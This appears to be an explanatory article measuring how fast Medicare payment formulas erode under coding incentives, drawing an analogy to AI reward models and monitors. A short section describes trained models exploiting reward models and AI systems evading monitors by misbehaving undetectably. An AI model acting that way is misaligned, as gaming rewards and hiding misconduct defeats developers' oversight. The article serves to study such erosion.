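# How Fast Optimizers Erode a Learned Scoring Rule: Calibrating Models on Medicare Coding Data

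## Two Medicare payment formulas and the question they can answer

Medicare is the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. The federal agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), pays for much of the care by formula. When a hospital admits a Medicare patient or a private insurer enrolls one, CMS computes a payment from a short description of the patient, chiefly age, sex and diagnosis codes. CMS fits the weights in these formulas to cost records from earlier patients. The hospital or insurer that receives the payment also supplies the diagnosis codes.

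Each of these formulas is a scoring rule, which is a formula fitted to data that turns reported features into a number that a reward depends on. Those who gain from a high score have a reason to change what they report, and the relationship found in the original data may then no longer hold. Erosion is the loss of accuracy that results when people or systems optimize a score.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The law does not specify how fast a formula stops measuring what CMS, or anyone else, fitted it to measure once a reward depends on it. Developers of artificial intelligence have a stake in that question because they train and supervise their systems with learned scoring rules. Medicare is one of the few places where auditors and economists have measured the process,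 and they have done so since the 1980s.

### Hospitals: one weight for each stay

Traditional fee-for-service Medicare pays providers mostly by service. The large exception is inpatient hospital care, for which CMS pays a set amount per stay. According to CMS's *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)*, this amount reflects average national resource use for similar patients rather than the cost of the individual patient. A hospital that treats a patient for less than the set amount keeps the difference.

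The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress on these payments, describes the steps in *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025). The hospital reports a principal diagnosis, which is the main problem that required inpatient care, and up to 24 secondary diagnoses and up to 25 procedures. Medicare uses these and the patient's age, sex and discharge status to assign the stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG). The 2026 system has 346 base groups. Most of them split into two or three severity levels, depending on whether the secondary diagnoses include a complication or accompanying illness and whether it is a major one, for a total of 772 DRGs.

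Each group has a weight, the expected cost of its stays relative to the average across all groups. Medicare multiplies the weight by each of two base rates, $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital in fiscal 2026, after adjusting both for local wages. It pays extra for teaching hospitals, hospitals with many poor patients and extraordinarily costly stays. Without these adjustments and add-ons, a hospital would receive $7,277 for a hypothetical stay with a weight of 1.0. If one more secondary diagnosis moved the same stay into a group with a hypothetical weight of 1.4, the hospital would receive about $2,900 more. The average weight of a set of stays is its case-mix index, which rises when patients are sicker and also when hospitals describe the same patients more fully.

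CMS revises the groups and their weights every year. DataGen's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule Payment Brief* (2025), a summary for hospitals, reports that the standard calculations behind the fiscal 2026 rates used Medicare claims from fiscal 2024 and hospital cost reports from fiscal 2023. The claims come from hospitals paid under the formula, so a change in their coding habits affects the formula about two years later. If hospitals nationwide began to record a complication in milder cases, the average cost of stays in the higher severity group would fall, and refitting the formula on those claims would tend to lower that group's weight.

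### Private plans: one score for each member

In 2025, 55 percent of eligible beneficiaries got their coverage through Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays a fixed sum per member. As MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024) explains, each plan bids the amount it would charge to cover an average beneficiary, and CMS compares the bid with a benchmark derived from fee-for-service spending in the plan's counties. The plan's base rate is the lower of the two. CMS then multiplies the base rate by the member's risk score, the member's predicted cost relative to a fee-for-service average of 1.0. A plan that bids below the benchmark also receives between 50 and 70 percent of the gap between its bid and the risk-adjusted benchmark to spend on extra benefits, so a higher risk score raises both payments.

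A member's score is a sum of weights. CMS sorts diagnosis codes into hierarchical condition categories (HCCs) and gives each category a weight. It then adds a weight for the member's age and sex, and others for certain combinations of illnesses and for having five or more categories. To avoid double counting, when a member has both a severe and a milder form of a related illness, only the severe form counts. CMS (2023) published the full table of weights for the current model, V28, which was fitted on Medicare data from 2018 and 2019. V28 replaced an older model, V24, in stages between 2024 and 2026. A score of 1.0 represented $10,402.34 of yearly spending.

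CMS estimates this formula's weights from fee-for-service claims, but uses the records of a different group, members of private plans, to determine the payments. Most diagnoses in fee-for-service claims come from doctors' offices and outpatient clinics, which Medicare tends to pay by procedure. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) notes that this gives doctors little financial reason to record every condition a patient has. Private insurers do have a financial reason, because their payments depend on the recorded diagnoses. They forward the codes that doctors submit, and they can add to them. A plan may send a nurse or a questionnaire to assess a member's health, or commission a chart review, in which contractors or software search old medical records for unreported conditions. From 2027, under CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates*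 (2026), a diagnosis from a chart review with no link to a medical visit will no longer count, except for members who have switched insurers.

### One patient, coded two ways

In *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), the health policy research organization KFF calculates a plan's payments for a fictional patient, Mr. Smith. He is 73, lives at home, and received treatment last year for type 2 diabetes and heart failure. His plan gets $12,000 a year for a member with a risk score of 1.0. In the first version the plan codes him as fee-for-service Medicare would. In the second, a chart review finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity.

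| | Coded as in fee-for-service | One diagnosis added |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70–74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity | – | 0.186 |
| Sum | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Score after both adjustments | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Yearly payment | $10,943 | $12,911 |

KFF misprints the heart failure weight as 0.336. The CMS table lists 0.360, and only that figure produces KFF's total. The table applies to 2026 because Shapiro (2025), in *Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information*, told insurers that scores for that year would be based entirely on this model.

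CMS adjusts the sum twice before using it to set the payment. It first divides by 1.067 to bring the average fee-for-service score back to 1.0, because that average has risen since the years used to fit the formula. It then reduces the result by 5.9 percent, the minimum correction the law requires for heavier coding in private plans. The reduction is the same for every plan, including one that codes no more heavily than fee-for-service doctors do.

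The added diagnosis raises the plan's payment by $1,968 a year, or 18 percent. Each hundredth of a point of weight brings this plan about $106 per member per year (calculated from KFF's figures). An insurer can work out the added payment for every condition in the table before deciding how much to spend looking for it.

### Why more coding need not be fraud

In the example, Mr. Smith has the condition, and his chart supports the diagnosis. Upcoding means reporting diagnoses that are more severe or more numerous than the patient's condition supports. It does occur, and some of it is fraud. Coding intensity is broader. It is how much higher a group's risk scores are than the same people's scores would be in fee-for-service Medicare, whether or not the extra codes are correct. MedPAC lists more complete documentation and fraudulent data among the causes of coding intensity, and says that in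 many cases they can't be separated with the available data. In a passage that appears in *CMS Finalizes Risk Adjustment Model in 2024 Rate Announcement*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, CMS refers to categories open to "intentional or unintentional discretionary coding variation".

A correct diagnosis can make a score less accurate because of the data used to fit the weights. When fee-for-service doctors leave a condition off their claims, the cost of treating it still appears in the records, and the fitting procedure attributes that cost to whatever else is on the claim. Some of the cost of unrecorded obesity is therefore already included in the weights for age, diabetes and heart failure.

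In an invented example, 40 of 100 fee-for-service patients are obese, and obesity adds $2,000 a year to each one's cost, or $80,000 in all. Doctors record it for only 10 of the 40, at random. A model fitted to these claims compares those 10 with the other 90. The 90 include 30 obese patients, whose extra cost averages $667 per person across the 90, so the model adds $667 to everyone's base amount and assigns the remaining $1,333 to the obesity code. For this group, the added payments equal the $80,000 in added cost, with $66,667 coming through the base amount and $13,333 through the codes. If a private plan enrolled 100 people exactly like them and correctly recorded all 40 cases, the plan would receive $66,667 plus $53,333, or $120,000, for the same $80,000 of cost.

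Research on strategic behavior usually distinguishes gaming from improvement. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a student who games an admissions rule by changing schools to get a better class rank, while another becomes a better candidate by studying more. Mr. Smith's chart review fits neither category well. It� leaves his health unchanged and makes his record more truthful, but it probably makes the prediction of his cost worse. Counting false codes would therefore miss part of the erosion.

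### Strategic classification and performative prediction

Strategic classification studies prediction rules whose subjects can change their features, at some cost, after they learn the rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other then alters the input to get a better result. They note that financial policy-makers know the problem as Goodhart's law. The second player's best response is the change that maximizes the reward minus the cost of making it. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, apply the idea to Medicare Advantage, where the insurer is the second player and its costs include fees to chart review contractors. Their method needs data free of manipulation, which they say can come from a period before the rule was in use or from a payment regime without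 the incentive.

A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcomes or data it concerns. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that judges an applicant likely to default, charges a high interest rate as a result, and so makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case in which the data change because people deliberately respond to the rule. The broader framework also covers repeated refitting, in which the model's owner sees that the data have shifted and refits the model, which shifts the data again. The yearly revision of hospital weights is one such cycle. Under some conditions, such a cycle settles at a model that refitting no longer changes, although that model need not be the most accurate one available.

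### Reward models and monitors

A reward model is trained to predict human judgments, and developers use its output as the reward when training another model. Typically, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and developers fit the reward model to those choices. They then adjust the second model so that its answers score higher. The judgments cover the kinds of answers people saw, but training can lead the second model to produce answers well outside that range, which score highly but which people would dislike. The human judgments have the role that fee-for-service claims have in Medicare Advantage, and the model being trained has the role of the insurer.

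A monitor is a model or rule that scores an AI system's behavior or reasoning for signs of misconduct. It puts pressure on the system to lower its score only when something depends on that score, as when developers penalize flagged behavior in training or keep the versions of the system that trigger the fewest flags. The system can then lower its score by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor fails to detect.

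### What makes Medicare a useful case

Most results in strategic classification assume that the people under a rule know it completely, as *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) observes. That assumption is doubtful for many commercial algorithms, whose owners keep them secret, but it is nearly true in Medicare Advantage, because CMS publishes the payment rule's weights to three decimal places before the payment year begins.

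Enough money is at stake to reward serious effort on coding. MedPAC projects payments to private plans of $615 billion in 2026, and attributes $22 billion of that to coding differences that remain after the 5.9 percent deduction. Medicare and its beneficiaries spent $109.3 billion on inpatient stays under the hospital formula in fiscal 2023. The records also cover decades, since Medicare began paying hospitals by DRG in 1983 and added risk-based payment for private plans in 1985. Because CMS has changed its formulas on known dates, investigators can compare coding before and after a change.

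Fee-for-service Medicare provides a comparison group for the private plans. It covers tens of millions of people with the same entitlement, and their doctors have much less to gain from recording another diagnosis. The comparison is imperfect, partly because some fee-for-service doctors now belong to groups that share in savings and so also have a reason to code more. MedPAC still finds heavier coding in the private plans, though. People who join private plans also tend to cost less than their risk scores predict even before they enroll, and an investigator who ignored this would mistake a difference in who enrolls for an effect of coding. The hospital formula has no ready comparison group, because most acute-care hospitals work under the same incentive.

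The separation between the two populations also may not last. CMS has been developing a risk model fitted on the private plans' own data and had said it could begin phasing one in as early as 2027, but MedPAC (2026) reported in March that CMS did not propose one for that year. Under such a model, the insurers' coding would feed back into the weights, as the hospitals' coding already does.

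## Deciding what counts as erosion and in what units

Measuring how fast a score erodes requires a definition of erosion. It can mean that the average score drifts upward, that the score gets worse at separating high-cost patients from low-cost ones, or that a measured rise is only partly real. Each can happen without the others, so a figure for one can't be used as a figure for another.

### Three measures on five patients

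The table shows an invented example with five members of private plans. The second column gives the score each would have if nobody gained from coding. The example assumes that this score predicts the member's cost exactly, which no real risk score does. In the even case, insurers add codes that raise every score by 20 percent. In the uneven case, A and C are enrolled with an insurer that reviews old charts and finds codes that add 0.50 to each one's score, while B, D and E are enrolled with an insurer that adds no codes.

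| Member | Without the incentive | Even inflation | Uneven inflation | Uneven, after one deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| D | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| E | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.40 | 1.17 |
| Average | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

Inflation compares averages:

I = observed score / score without the incentive − 1

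In both cases it is 1.20 / 1.00 − 1, or 20 percent. Medicare has the observed score on file. Nobody can observe the score a plan's members would have received in fee-for-service Medicare, because they can't be enrolled in both at the same time. An analyst has to estimate that score from a reference population, meaning cases scored without the incentive to game, and every estimate of I depends on which population the analyst chooses.

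Accuracy concerns individual cases. A common measure is R², the squared correlation between score and cost, which is 1 when costs lie exactly on a straight line through the scores and 0 when the scores have no linear relation to cost. The loss is then:

accuracy loss = R² without the incentive − R² observed

R² stays at 1 in the even case, so the loss is zero, but it falls to 0.33 in the uneven case, a loss of 0.67. The uneven case also puts three of the ten pairs in the wrong order, because A now scores above B, and C scores above both D and E. Only these ordering errors matter for a reward model that just has to pick the better of two answers, since raising every score by the same proportion leaves the order unchanged.

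The real share concerns a change over time:

real share = rise in the score without the incentive / rise in the observed score

Suppose the same five people averaged 0.80 five years earlier, before any payment depended on the score. The observed average has since risen by 0.40, and 0.20 of that would have happened anyway because they got sicker, so the real share is 50 percent. If they had started at 0.90, the real share would be 33 percent, even though today's scores would be just as wrong. The real share therefore describes how the rise came about but is a poor measure of how wrong the scores are now.

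It helps to have an outside check on health. MedPAC cites a working paper by Meyers and colleagues on Medicare Advantage members whose primary care doctor joined a corporate practice. Two years later, their risk scores had risen by 25 percent, with no corresponding rise in the care they used or in risk scores derived from their drug data. Taken at face value, that puts the real share of the increase near zero. The drug data are better evidence than the flat use of care, which would be weak alone because such practices often receive a fixed sum per patient and so have a reason to limit care.

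### What one deduction can repair

A regulator who knows that I is 20 percent can divide every score by 1.2. This restores all five scores in the even case, but in the uneven case it restores only the average and leaves every score wrong, as the last column shows. The insurer that reviews charts gets 35 percent more than its two members warrant, while the other, which added no codes, gets 17 percent less than its members warrant.

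Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give the general form of the problem. They write the observed value as x = η + mβγ. Here η is the value a person would show with no incentive, β is the weight the rule puts on x, m is how easy x is to manipulate, and γ is that person's ability to game. If γ is the same for everyone, gaming shifts all values by one amount, and subtracting that amount recovers η exactly. If γ varies, a high x may come from a high η or from a high γ, and the observer can't tell which. When η and γ are uncorrelated, the model gives:

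R² = Var(η) / (Var(η) + m²β² Var(γ))

This formula includes the spread of gaming across people but not its average level. As incentives grow, the observed value becomes more informative about who is good at gaming and less informative about η. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) derives this result for a broader class of signaling problems.

Frankel and Kartik also split the total error into a part that a better-fitted rule could remove and a part that is lost information, which no linear rule can recover from x while behavior stays the same. In the uneven case above, the deduction lowers the average squared error from 0.100 to 0.055, and the best linear refit would lower it only to 0.053. The deduction therefore removes nearly all the error that a linear correction could, but more than half of the original error remains. Ignoring diagnoses and giving everyone a score of 1.00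 would produce an error of 0.080.

How much accuracy falls also depends on whose scores rise. If the extra 0.50 had gone to D and E, the two costliest members, inflation would still be 20 percent, but R² would be 0.94 and every pair would be in the right order. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) found in simulations that manipulation can even improve predictions when the people a rule is meant to select are also the ones who can most easily change its features.

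In their field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, a smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them if their behavior looked like that of, for instance, a high earner. When the researchers disclosed the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23 percent on average, compared with about 8 percent for a model fitted to anticipate manipulation. Those figures measure lost accuracy, so they aren't comparable to a 23 percent rise in an average score.

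Medicare Advantage resembles the uneven case. In 2024, coding at the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8 percent below fee-for-service levels to about 20 percent above, according to MedPAC. After the flat 5.9 percent deduction, scores were about 13 percent too low at the lowest-coding insurer and about 13 percent too high at the highest-coding one (calculated from those figures). Insurers covering 16 percent of members coded so lightly that the deduction left them underpaid. A deduction of 12.8 percent would have corrected the average that year but left scores at the same two insurers about 20 percent too low and 5 percent too high.

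### Gross, net, and a percentage of what

Gross inflation is I before the regulator's deduction. Net inflation is what remains after a deduction d:

net inflation = (1 + I) × (1 − d) − 1

For members without end-stage kidney disease, MedPAC put gross inflation in 2024 at 14.7 percent of the fee-for-service score. The 5.9 percent deduction is a share of the larger private-plan score, so net inflation was 7.9 percent (1.147 × 0.941 = 1.079). Subtracting 5.9 from 14.7 gives 8.8 percent, which is too high because it ignores the difference in bases.

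The same difference determines how big a full correction has to be. MedPAC projects that private-plan scores in 2026 will be 10.3 percent above the fee-for-service level. If the fee-for-service score is 100, the regulator has to remove 10.3 from a private-plan score of 110.3, which is 9.3 percent. A deduction of 10.3 percent would leave scores about 1 percent too low. In general, the deduction that removes inflation of I is I / (1 + I). The two are close when I is small, but at 50 percent inflation the right deduction is only 33 percent.

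Readers can easily compare a gross figure with a net one by accident. Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) says that estimated overpayment from "upcoding", its word for all the extra coding, fell from 10 percent for 2025 to 4 percent for 2026. Both are net figures. The gross estimate for 2026 is also about 10 percent, so a reader who compared it with the net figure for 2025 would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

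Gross inflation is a better starting point than net inflation for measuring the speed of erosion, because net inflation also moves whenever the regulator changes the deduction. But gross inflation depends on the formula as well, so the speed has to be measured with one formula held fixed. Between 2023 and 2024, MedPAC's gross estimate fell from 17 to 14 percent as Medicare began to phase in V28, and an analyst who ignored the change of formula would conclude that erosion had reversed. Under the old V24 formula, gross inflation rose by 0.7 percentage points.

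The speed of erosion can also be measured in different units. If inflation (I) goes from 10 to 11.6 percent in a year, it has risen by 1.6 percentage points, or 16 percent of its starting level. The observed score has grown about 1.5 percent faster than the score without the incentive, since 1.116 / 1.100 is 1.0145. Dividing the percentage-point rise by 1 + I, with I at its starting level, gives this extra growth.

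MedPAC reports its trend in points, but several academic studies it cites use percent per year. One, by Hayford and Burns, found that from 2008 to 2013 risk scores grew about 1.2 percent a year faster for people who remained in private plans than for those in fee-for-service Medicare. Even converted to points, that figure doesn't measure growth in the program's average score, because people new to Medicare keep joining with scores that don't yet reflect any diagnoses.

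### Favorable selection

Payments can exceed costs without any extra coding. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* describes the payment formula's assumption that a private-plan member with a given set of diagnoses has the same underlying health, and so the same expected spending, as a comparable fee-for-service patient. Heavier coding violates this assumption by changing the recorded diagnoses. Favorable selection, the tendency of people who cost less than predicted to join private plans, also violates it.

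Two people with the same correctly recorded diagnoses might each have a predicted cost of $10,000. One avoids doctors and costs $6,000, and the other costs $14,000. The formula is right on average, but if the cheaper one joins a private plan, Medicare pays the plan based on $10,000. Many people cost less than predicted because spending is very skewed. Health Affairs Forefront reports that 70 percent of beneficiaries spend less than the mean, and that differences in risk scores explain little of the skew.

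MedPAC estimates that in every year from 2015 to 2023, selection raised payments by 9 to 11 percent of what the members would have cost in fee-for-service Medicare. In 2023 they would have cost 91 percent of the predicted amount. Since 1 / 0.91 is about 1.10, costs 9 percent below the prediction correspond to payments about 10 percent above cost.

The estimate starts from what people spent in fee-for-service Medicare before they switched and uses fee-for-service data to model how the difference changes afterward, so the plans' coding doesn't affect it. Insurers dispute the method, and a report by FTI Consulting, supported by two insurers' associations, objects to inferring private-plan costs from fee-for-service data. A Health Affairs Forefront article co-written by a former vice chair of MedPAC responds that the plans' own records are too incomplete to replace those data. A more serious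 uncertainty comes from extrapolation. Only about 26 percent of private-plan members without kidney failure in 2023 had usable earlier records, and MedPAC had to extrapolate to the rest. Two recent studies of people who joined when they first became eligible point to even larger selection, which makes it less likely that the extrapolation overstates selection.

The projected overpayment for 2026 is 14 percent of fee-for-service cost. Selection adds 11 points and net coding adds 4, with about 1 point offsetting them. Counting the full 14 percent as erosion would give a figure more than three times the net coding share.

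Some selection might still count as erosion. An insurer could design benefits to deter people whose scores underpredict their costs, which would exploit the score by choosing cases instead of changing what the insurer reports about them. The available estimates don't separate this from ordinary differences in who prefers private plans. But selection stayed about level for nine years, so it can't explain much of the growth in overpayment over that time, and leaving it out should have little effect on an estimate of the speed of erosion.

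### Why a half-life may not fit

A half-life would express the speed of erosion as a single number, but it is constant only if decay is exponential, meaning that accuracy loses the same fraction of what is left in every period. Accuracy after time t is then its starting value times e^(−λt), and the half-life is ln 2 / λ. Inflation has no such half-life because it starts at zero and grows.

Accuracy could decay exponentially, but the R² formula above suggests a different shape. Suppose the effective spread of gaming, mβ times the standard deviation of γ, grows from zero by an equal amount each year and matches the spread of η after ten years. R² is then 1 / (1 + (t/10)²), which is 0.99 after one year, 0.80 after five and 0.50 after ten. An analyst who fitted an exponential curve to the first year alone would report a half-life of about 70 years. The formula gives just over seven years for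 the next halving, from 0.50 to 0.25.

The pace isn't constant in the Medicare data either. Under V24, gross inflation grew by about 1.6 points a year from 2019 to 2023, then by 0.7 points in the following year. MedPAC says the trend may have fundamentally changed, but the pandemic also affected the earlier figures, and one new year isn't enough to tell. Because the series is so short, it is safer to report the loss over a stated period under an unchanged formula than to report a half-life.

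## Measuring coding growth in hospital payment

In 1981, two years before Medicare began paying hospitals by DRG, the physician Donald Simborg predicted that such a system would make patients look sicker on paper. Baker and Kronenfeld (1990) report in *Medicaid prospective payment* that Simborg found errors and omissions so common in hospital coding that more careful record-keeping alone could substantially raise the number of patients with a recorded complication. He called the shift toward more complex groups "DRG creep".

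A single yearly rate can describe coding growth if the growth is steady. But if hospitals make most of their coding changes soon after a new formula takes effect, the rate depends heavily on which years an analyst picks. Medicare has launched a DRG formula twice, in fiscal 1984 and fiscal 2008, and researchers have estimated coding growth both just after each launch and some years later.

### The first year of DRG payment

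Medicare paid hospitals more per patient in 1984 than it had projected, because the case-mix index had risen. In *The Medicare Case Mix Index Increase*, a RAND report, Carter and Ginsburg (1985) compared Medicare bills from 1981 with bills from fiscal 1984 and checked them against a second set of discharge records. The index had risen by 8.4 percent. They traced 2.1 points to changes in medical practice and none to the aging of patients, and attributed the remaining 6.2 points to documentation and coding. Because this figure is a remainder, it would also include any real change in patients that they failed to identify.

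Only part of the 6.2 points came from the new incentive. In a later article, which Baker and Kronenfeld cite, the same two researchers estimated that coding changes induced by DRG payment raised the index by 2.8 percent through fiscal 1984. The smaller figure measures erosion better because hospitals may have been improving their records for other reasons before payment depended on them.

An audit from the same period found DRG coding errors in 21 percent of hospital records. Of these errors, 62 percent favored the hospital, compared with the roughly half expected if mistakes were random. Together, the errors raised the index by 1.9 percent. Such an audit counts only codes that the chart doesn't support, so it misses growth from recording true complications more thoroughly. It also measures the level of error at one time, and some of that error may predate 1984.

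Carter and Ginsburg couldn't yet tell whether the coding growth was a one-time adjustment or the start of continuing inflation. Baker and Kronenfeld tracked the timing more closely by following claims month by month in South Carolina's Medicaid program, which switched to DRG payment in early 1986. They thought "jump" described the change better than "creep". Hospitals reported complications for 8.6 percent of newborns in the first half of 1985 and 12.7 percent in December, just before the switch. The rate averaged 27.9 percent over the year that began in March 1986, with no further upward trend.

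The payment weights gave hospitals a strong reason to look for complications. A normal newborn had a weight of 0.29, while a newborn with "other significant problems" had a weight of 0.83, and almost any complication qualified. The share of newborns in that second group rose from 1.3 to 8.1 percent. The share who died or were transferred, which a coder can't easily change, barely moved, from 2.6 to 2.7 percent. The statewide rate of low-birth-weight births was also flat. The state had allowed for case-mix growth worth about 3 percent of its hospital spending, but the increase among newborns alone raised that spending by 5.5 percent.

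This jump may have been unusually fast. Hospitals had already spent more than two years learning to code for Medicare's DRGs, and they mainly had to extend those habits to wards with few Medicare patients. One year of data after the switch is also not enough to rule out a slow drift later.

### Recoding old charts

Researchers can separate real change from coding change through chart re-abstraction, in which independent coders recode a sample of old medical records to one fixed standard. In an invented example, the hospitals' codes give an average weight of 1.00 in the first year and 1.03 in the second, while the independent coders' codes give 0.99 and 1.01. Because the independent coders applied the same standard in both years, 0.02 of the 0.03 rise is real and the other 0.01 is coding change. The first-year gap of 0.01 isn't counted because it predates the period.

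Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990), in *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index is DRG Creep?*, applied the method to 7,887 Medicare charts from a nationally representative sample. About two-thirds of the rise in the case mix index between 1986 and 1987 was real. The rest came mostly from more complete coding and partly from changes to the grouper, the software that assigns each stay to a DRG. Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1991), in *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?*, repeated the analysis for the following year and found that only half of the index's 3.3 percent rise was real.

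Creep between 1987 and 1988 was therefore about 1.65 points. Creep in the year before can be estimated from what each rise cost Medicare. The 3.3 percent rise cost $1.5 billion, so the earlier rise, which cost $1 billion, was about 2.2 percent. A third of that was creep, or about 0.7 points. This estimate is rough because the $1 billion is a round number, and it may be slightly low because total payments were probably smaller in the earlier year. On these estimates, real severity grew by about 1.5 points in each year, and most of the acceleration came from coding.

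Both creep figures are more likely too low than too high, because re-abstraction can miss some of the creep. MedPAC (2011) pointed out, in a letter about a later dispute, that the independent coders see only what the doctor wrote. Some hospitals hired documentation specialists to get doctors to describe their patients' conditions more specifically. If the notes become more detailed but the patients are no sicker, independent coders will record the extra detail as a real rise in severity. MedPAC was writing about the years after 2007, but hospitals in the 1980s also earned more when a doctor wrote down a complication.

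Creep did not continue at its 1988 rate of 1.65 points a year. From 1998 to 2007 the national index grew by an average of 0.1 percent a year, and it fell in five of the ten years. Creep can occur while the index is flat if real severity is falling. But for creep to have continued at the 1988 rate, real severity would have had to fall by about 1.5 points a year for a decade, and hospitals maintained that it was rising.

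### The second launch, in 2008

In fiscal 2008 CMS replaced 538 DRGs with 745 new ones that took more account of how ill a patient was, according to a CMS fact sheet (2010). Many types of stay now had three severity levels instead of two. CMS also rewrote the list of secondary diagnoses that count as a complication, removing most general descriptions of chronic disease. Hospitals no longer earned more for recording a chronic condition in general terms, but they did for recording a specific acute form of it.

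CMS's actuaries studied earlier major changes to the DRGs and Maryland's experience with a similar system, and forecast that coding changes would eventually raise payments by 4.8 percent, according to an appendix to MedPAC's March report (MedPAC, 2010). CMS planned to offset this by cutting its rates by 1.2, 1.8 and 1.8 percent over three years. The American Hospital Association (2007) told its members that the cuts would total more than $20 billion over five years. Congress limited them to 0.6 percent in 2008 and 0.9 percent in 2009. CMS couldn't offset the coding changes by refitting the weights instead, because the newest claims available for the 2008 weights dated from 2006.

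To measure what hospitals then did, CMS and MedPAC ran the same claims through both the old formula and the new one:

coding effect = (new index / old index, on 2009 claims) / (new index / old index, on 2007 claims) − 1

Both indexes are calculated from the same 2009 claims, so differences in who was admitted can't explain the gap between them. The old formula paid more for a chronic condition whether it was described generally or specifically, so replacing general descriptions with specific ones left the old index nearly unchanged and raised the new one. The 2007 claims show how far the two indexes differ when hospitals have no reason to tailor their coding to the new formula. In a May letter, MedPAC (2010) calculated that the new index was 5.6 percent above the old one on 2009 claims and 0.2 percent above it on 2007 claims. Dividing 1.056 by 1.002 gives 1.054, so estimated coding growth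 was 5.4 percent, the same figure CMS had reached.

The change in coding was broad as well as quick. In types of stay with three severity levels, the share of cases at the highest level rose by more than 6 percentage points in 2008 and by more than 3 in 2009. MedPAC found a shift toward the top level in all but one of the 259 types that the new system divided by severity.

By 2010 the cumulative effect had reached 6.0 to 6.25 percent. CMS had phased in the new payment weights, so part of the growth in 2009 came from the weights rather than from hospitals. When MedPAC used the final weights for 2008 as well, the yearly effects were 3.5 percent in 2008, 2.7 percent in 2009 and 0.8 percent in 2010. These add up to more than the cumulative estimate because they use different weights for 2008.

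### What the hospitals disputed

The official estimates imply that hospital patients became slightly less sick. The reported index rose by 1.9 percent in 2008, but CMS attributed a 2.5 percent increase to coding, so real case mix must have fallen by 0.6 percent. Hospital associations called this implausible, arguing that simpler care had been moving to outpatient clinics, so the remaining hospital patients must have been sicker on average. *Trends in Case-Mix in the Medicare Population* (Deb 2010), a study presented to three hospital associations, examined whether patients had become sicker, and Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital IPPS* quotes the conclusion that the Medicare population was "indeed getting sicker".

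However, the average hospital stay can get cheaper even as the population gets sicker. Surgical stays have much higher weights than other stays, and MedPAC found that their share of stays fell every year from 2008 to 2010. The old index fell by 1.3 percent over those years. If the shares of surgical stays and of stays with a complication had remained at their 2007 levels, it would have risen by 0.7 percent, close to its usual growth. Hospitals wouldn't cause a fall in surgery by coding differently.

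The associations also argued that hospitals might have stopped recording the general chronic diagnoses that no longer raised their payments. This would lower the old index and so exaggerate the gap between the two indexes. MedPAC accepted that this was possible and calculated that it could account for at most 0.36 points of the 2009 estimate.

*Becker's Hospital Review's Analysis Suggests CMS’ IPPS Coding Adjustment Flawed* reports a harder objection from Joseph Newhouse, a co-author of the RAND recoding studies, who thought the method didn't separate changes in coding from real changes in patients. CMS designed the new formula to detect differences in severity that the old one ignored. If more patients really did arrive with major complications, the new index would rise, the old one might not, and CMS would count the difference as coding. But real severity is unlikely to explain most of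 the effect, because it would have had to jump across nearly every type of illness in the year the new formula took effect, after a decade in which the index had hardly moved.

The effect could be large even by the hospitals' own account. KFF Health News' *Behind The Fiscal Cliff Deal, A Prolonged Hospital Finance Fight* quotes an American Hospital Association official saying that Medicare "overdid it by about 35 percent" in taking money back. If the 5.4 percent estimate were too high by the same proportion, the true figure would be about 4 percent.

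The correction took far longer than the erosion. CMS actuaries put the overpayments for 2008 and 2009 at $6.9 billion, or 5.8 percent of a year's payments. The agency recovered half in fiscal 2011 and half in fiscal 2012 (CMS, 2011). It also needed a permanent cut of 3.9 percent to prevent further overpayments, but postponed it for fear that making both cuts at once would disrupt hospitals' finances. The law at the time did not let CMS recover overpayments made after 2009. Congress later ordered it to recover another $11 billion for 2008 to 2010 through lower rates in fiscal 2014 to 2017. CMS's *Estimate of Medicare Documentation and Coding Adjustments* (2016) put the expected total at $10.95 billion, nearly half of it in 2017, nine years after the new formula took effect.

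### Growth after 2011

In *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024) studied what happened once the new system was established. They used data on about 38 million hospital stays in five states, paid for by Medicare and other insurers. For each type of stay, they fitted a model to 2011 data to predict whether a hospital would code a patient at the highest severity level. The model's inputs were the hospital and the patient's age, sex, race, insurer, earlier illnesses and length of stay. They then applied the model to later patients to estimate how many would have been coded at the highest level if hospitals had kept coding as they did in 2011.

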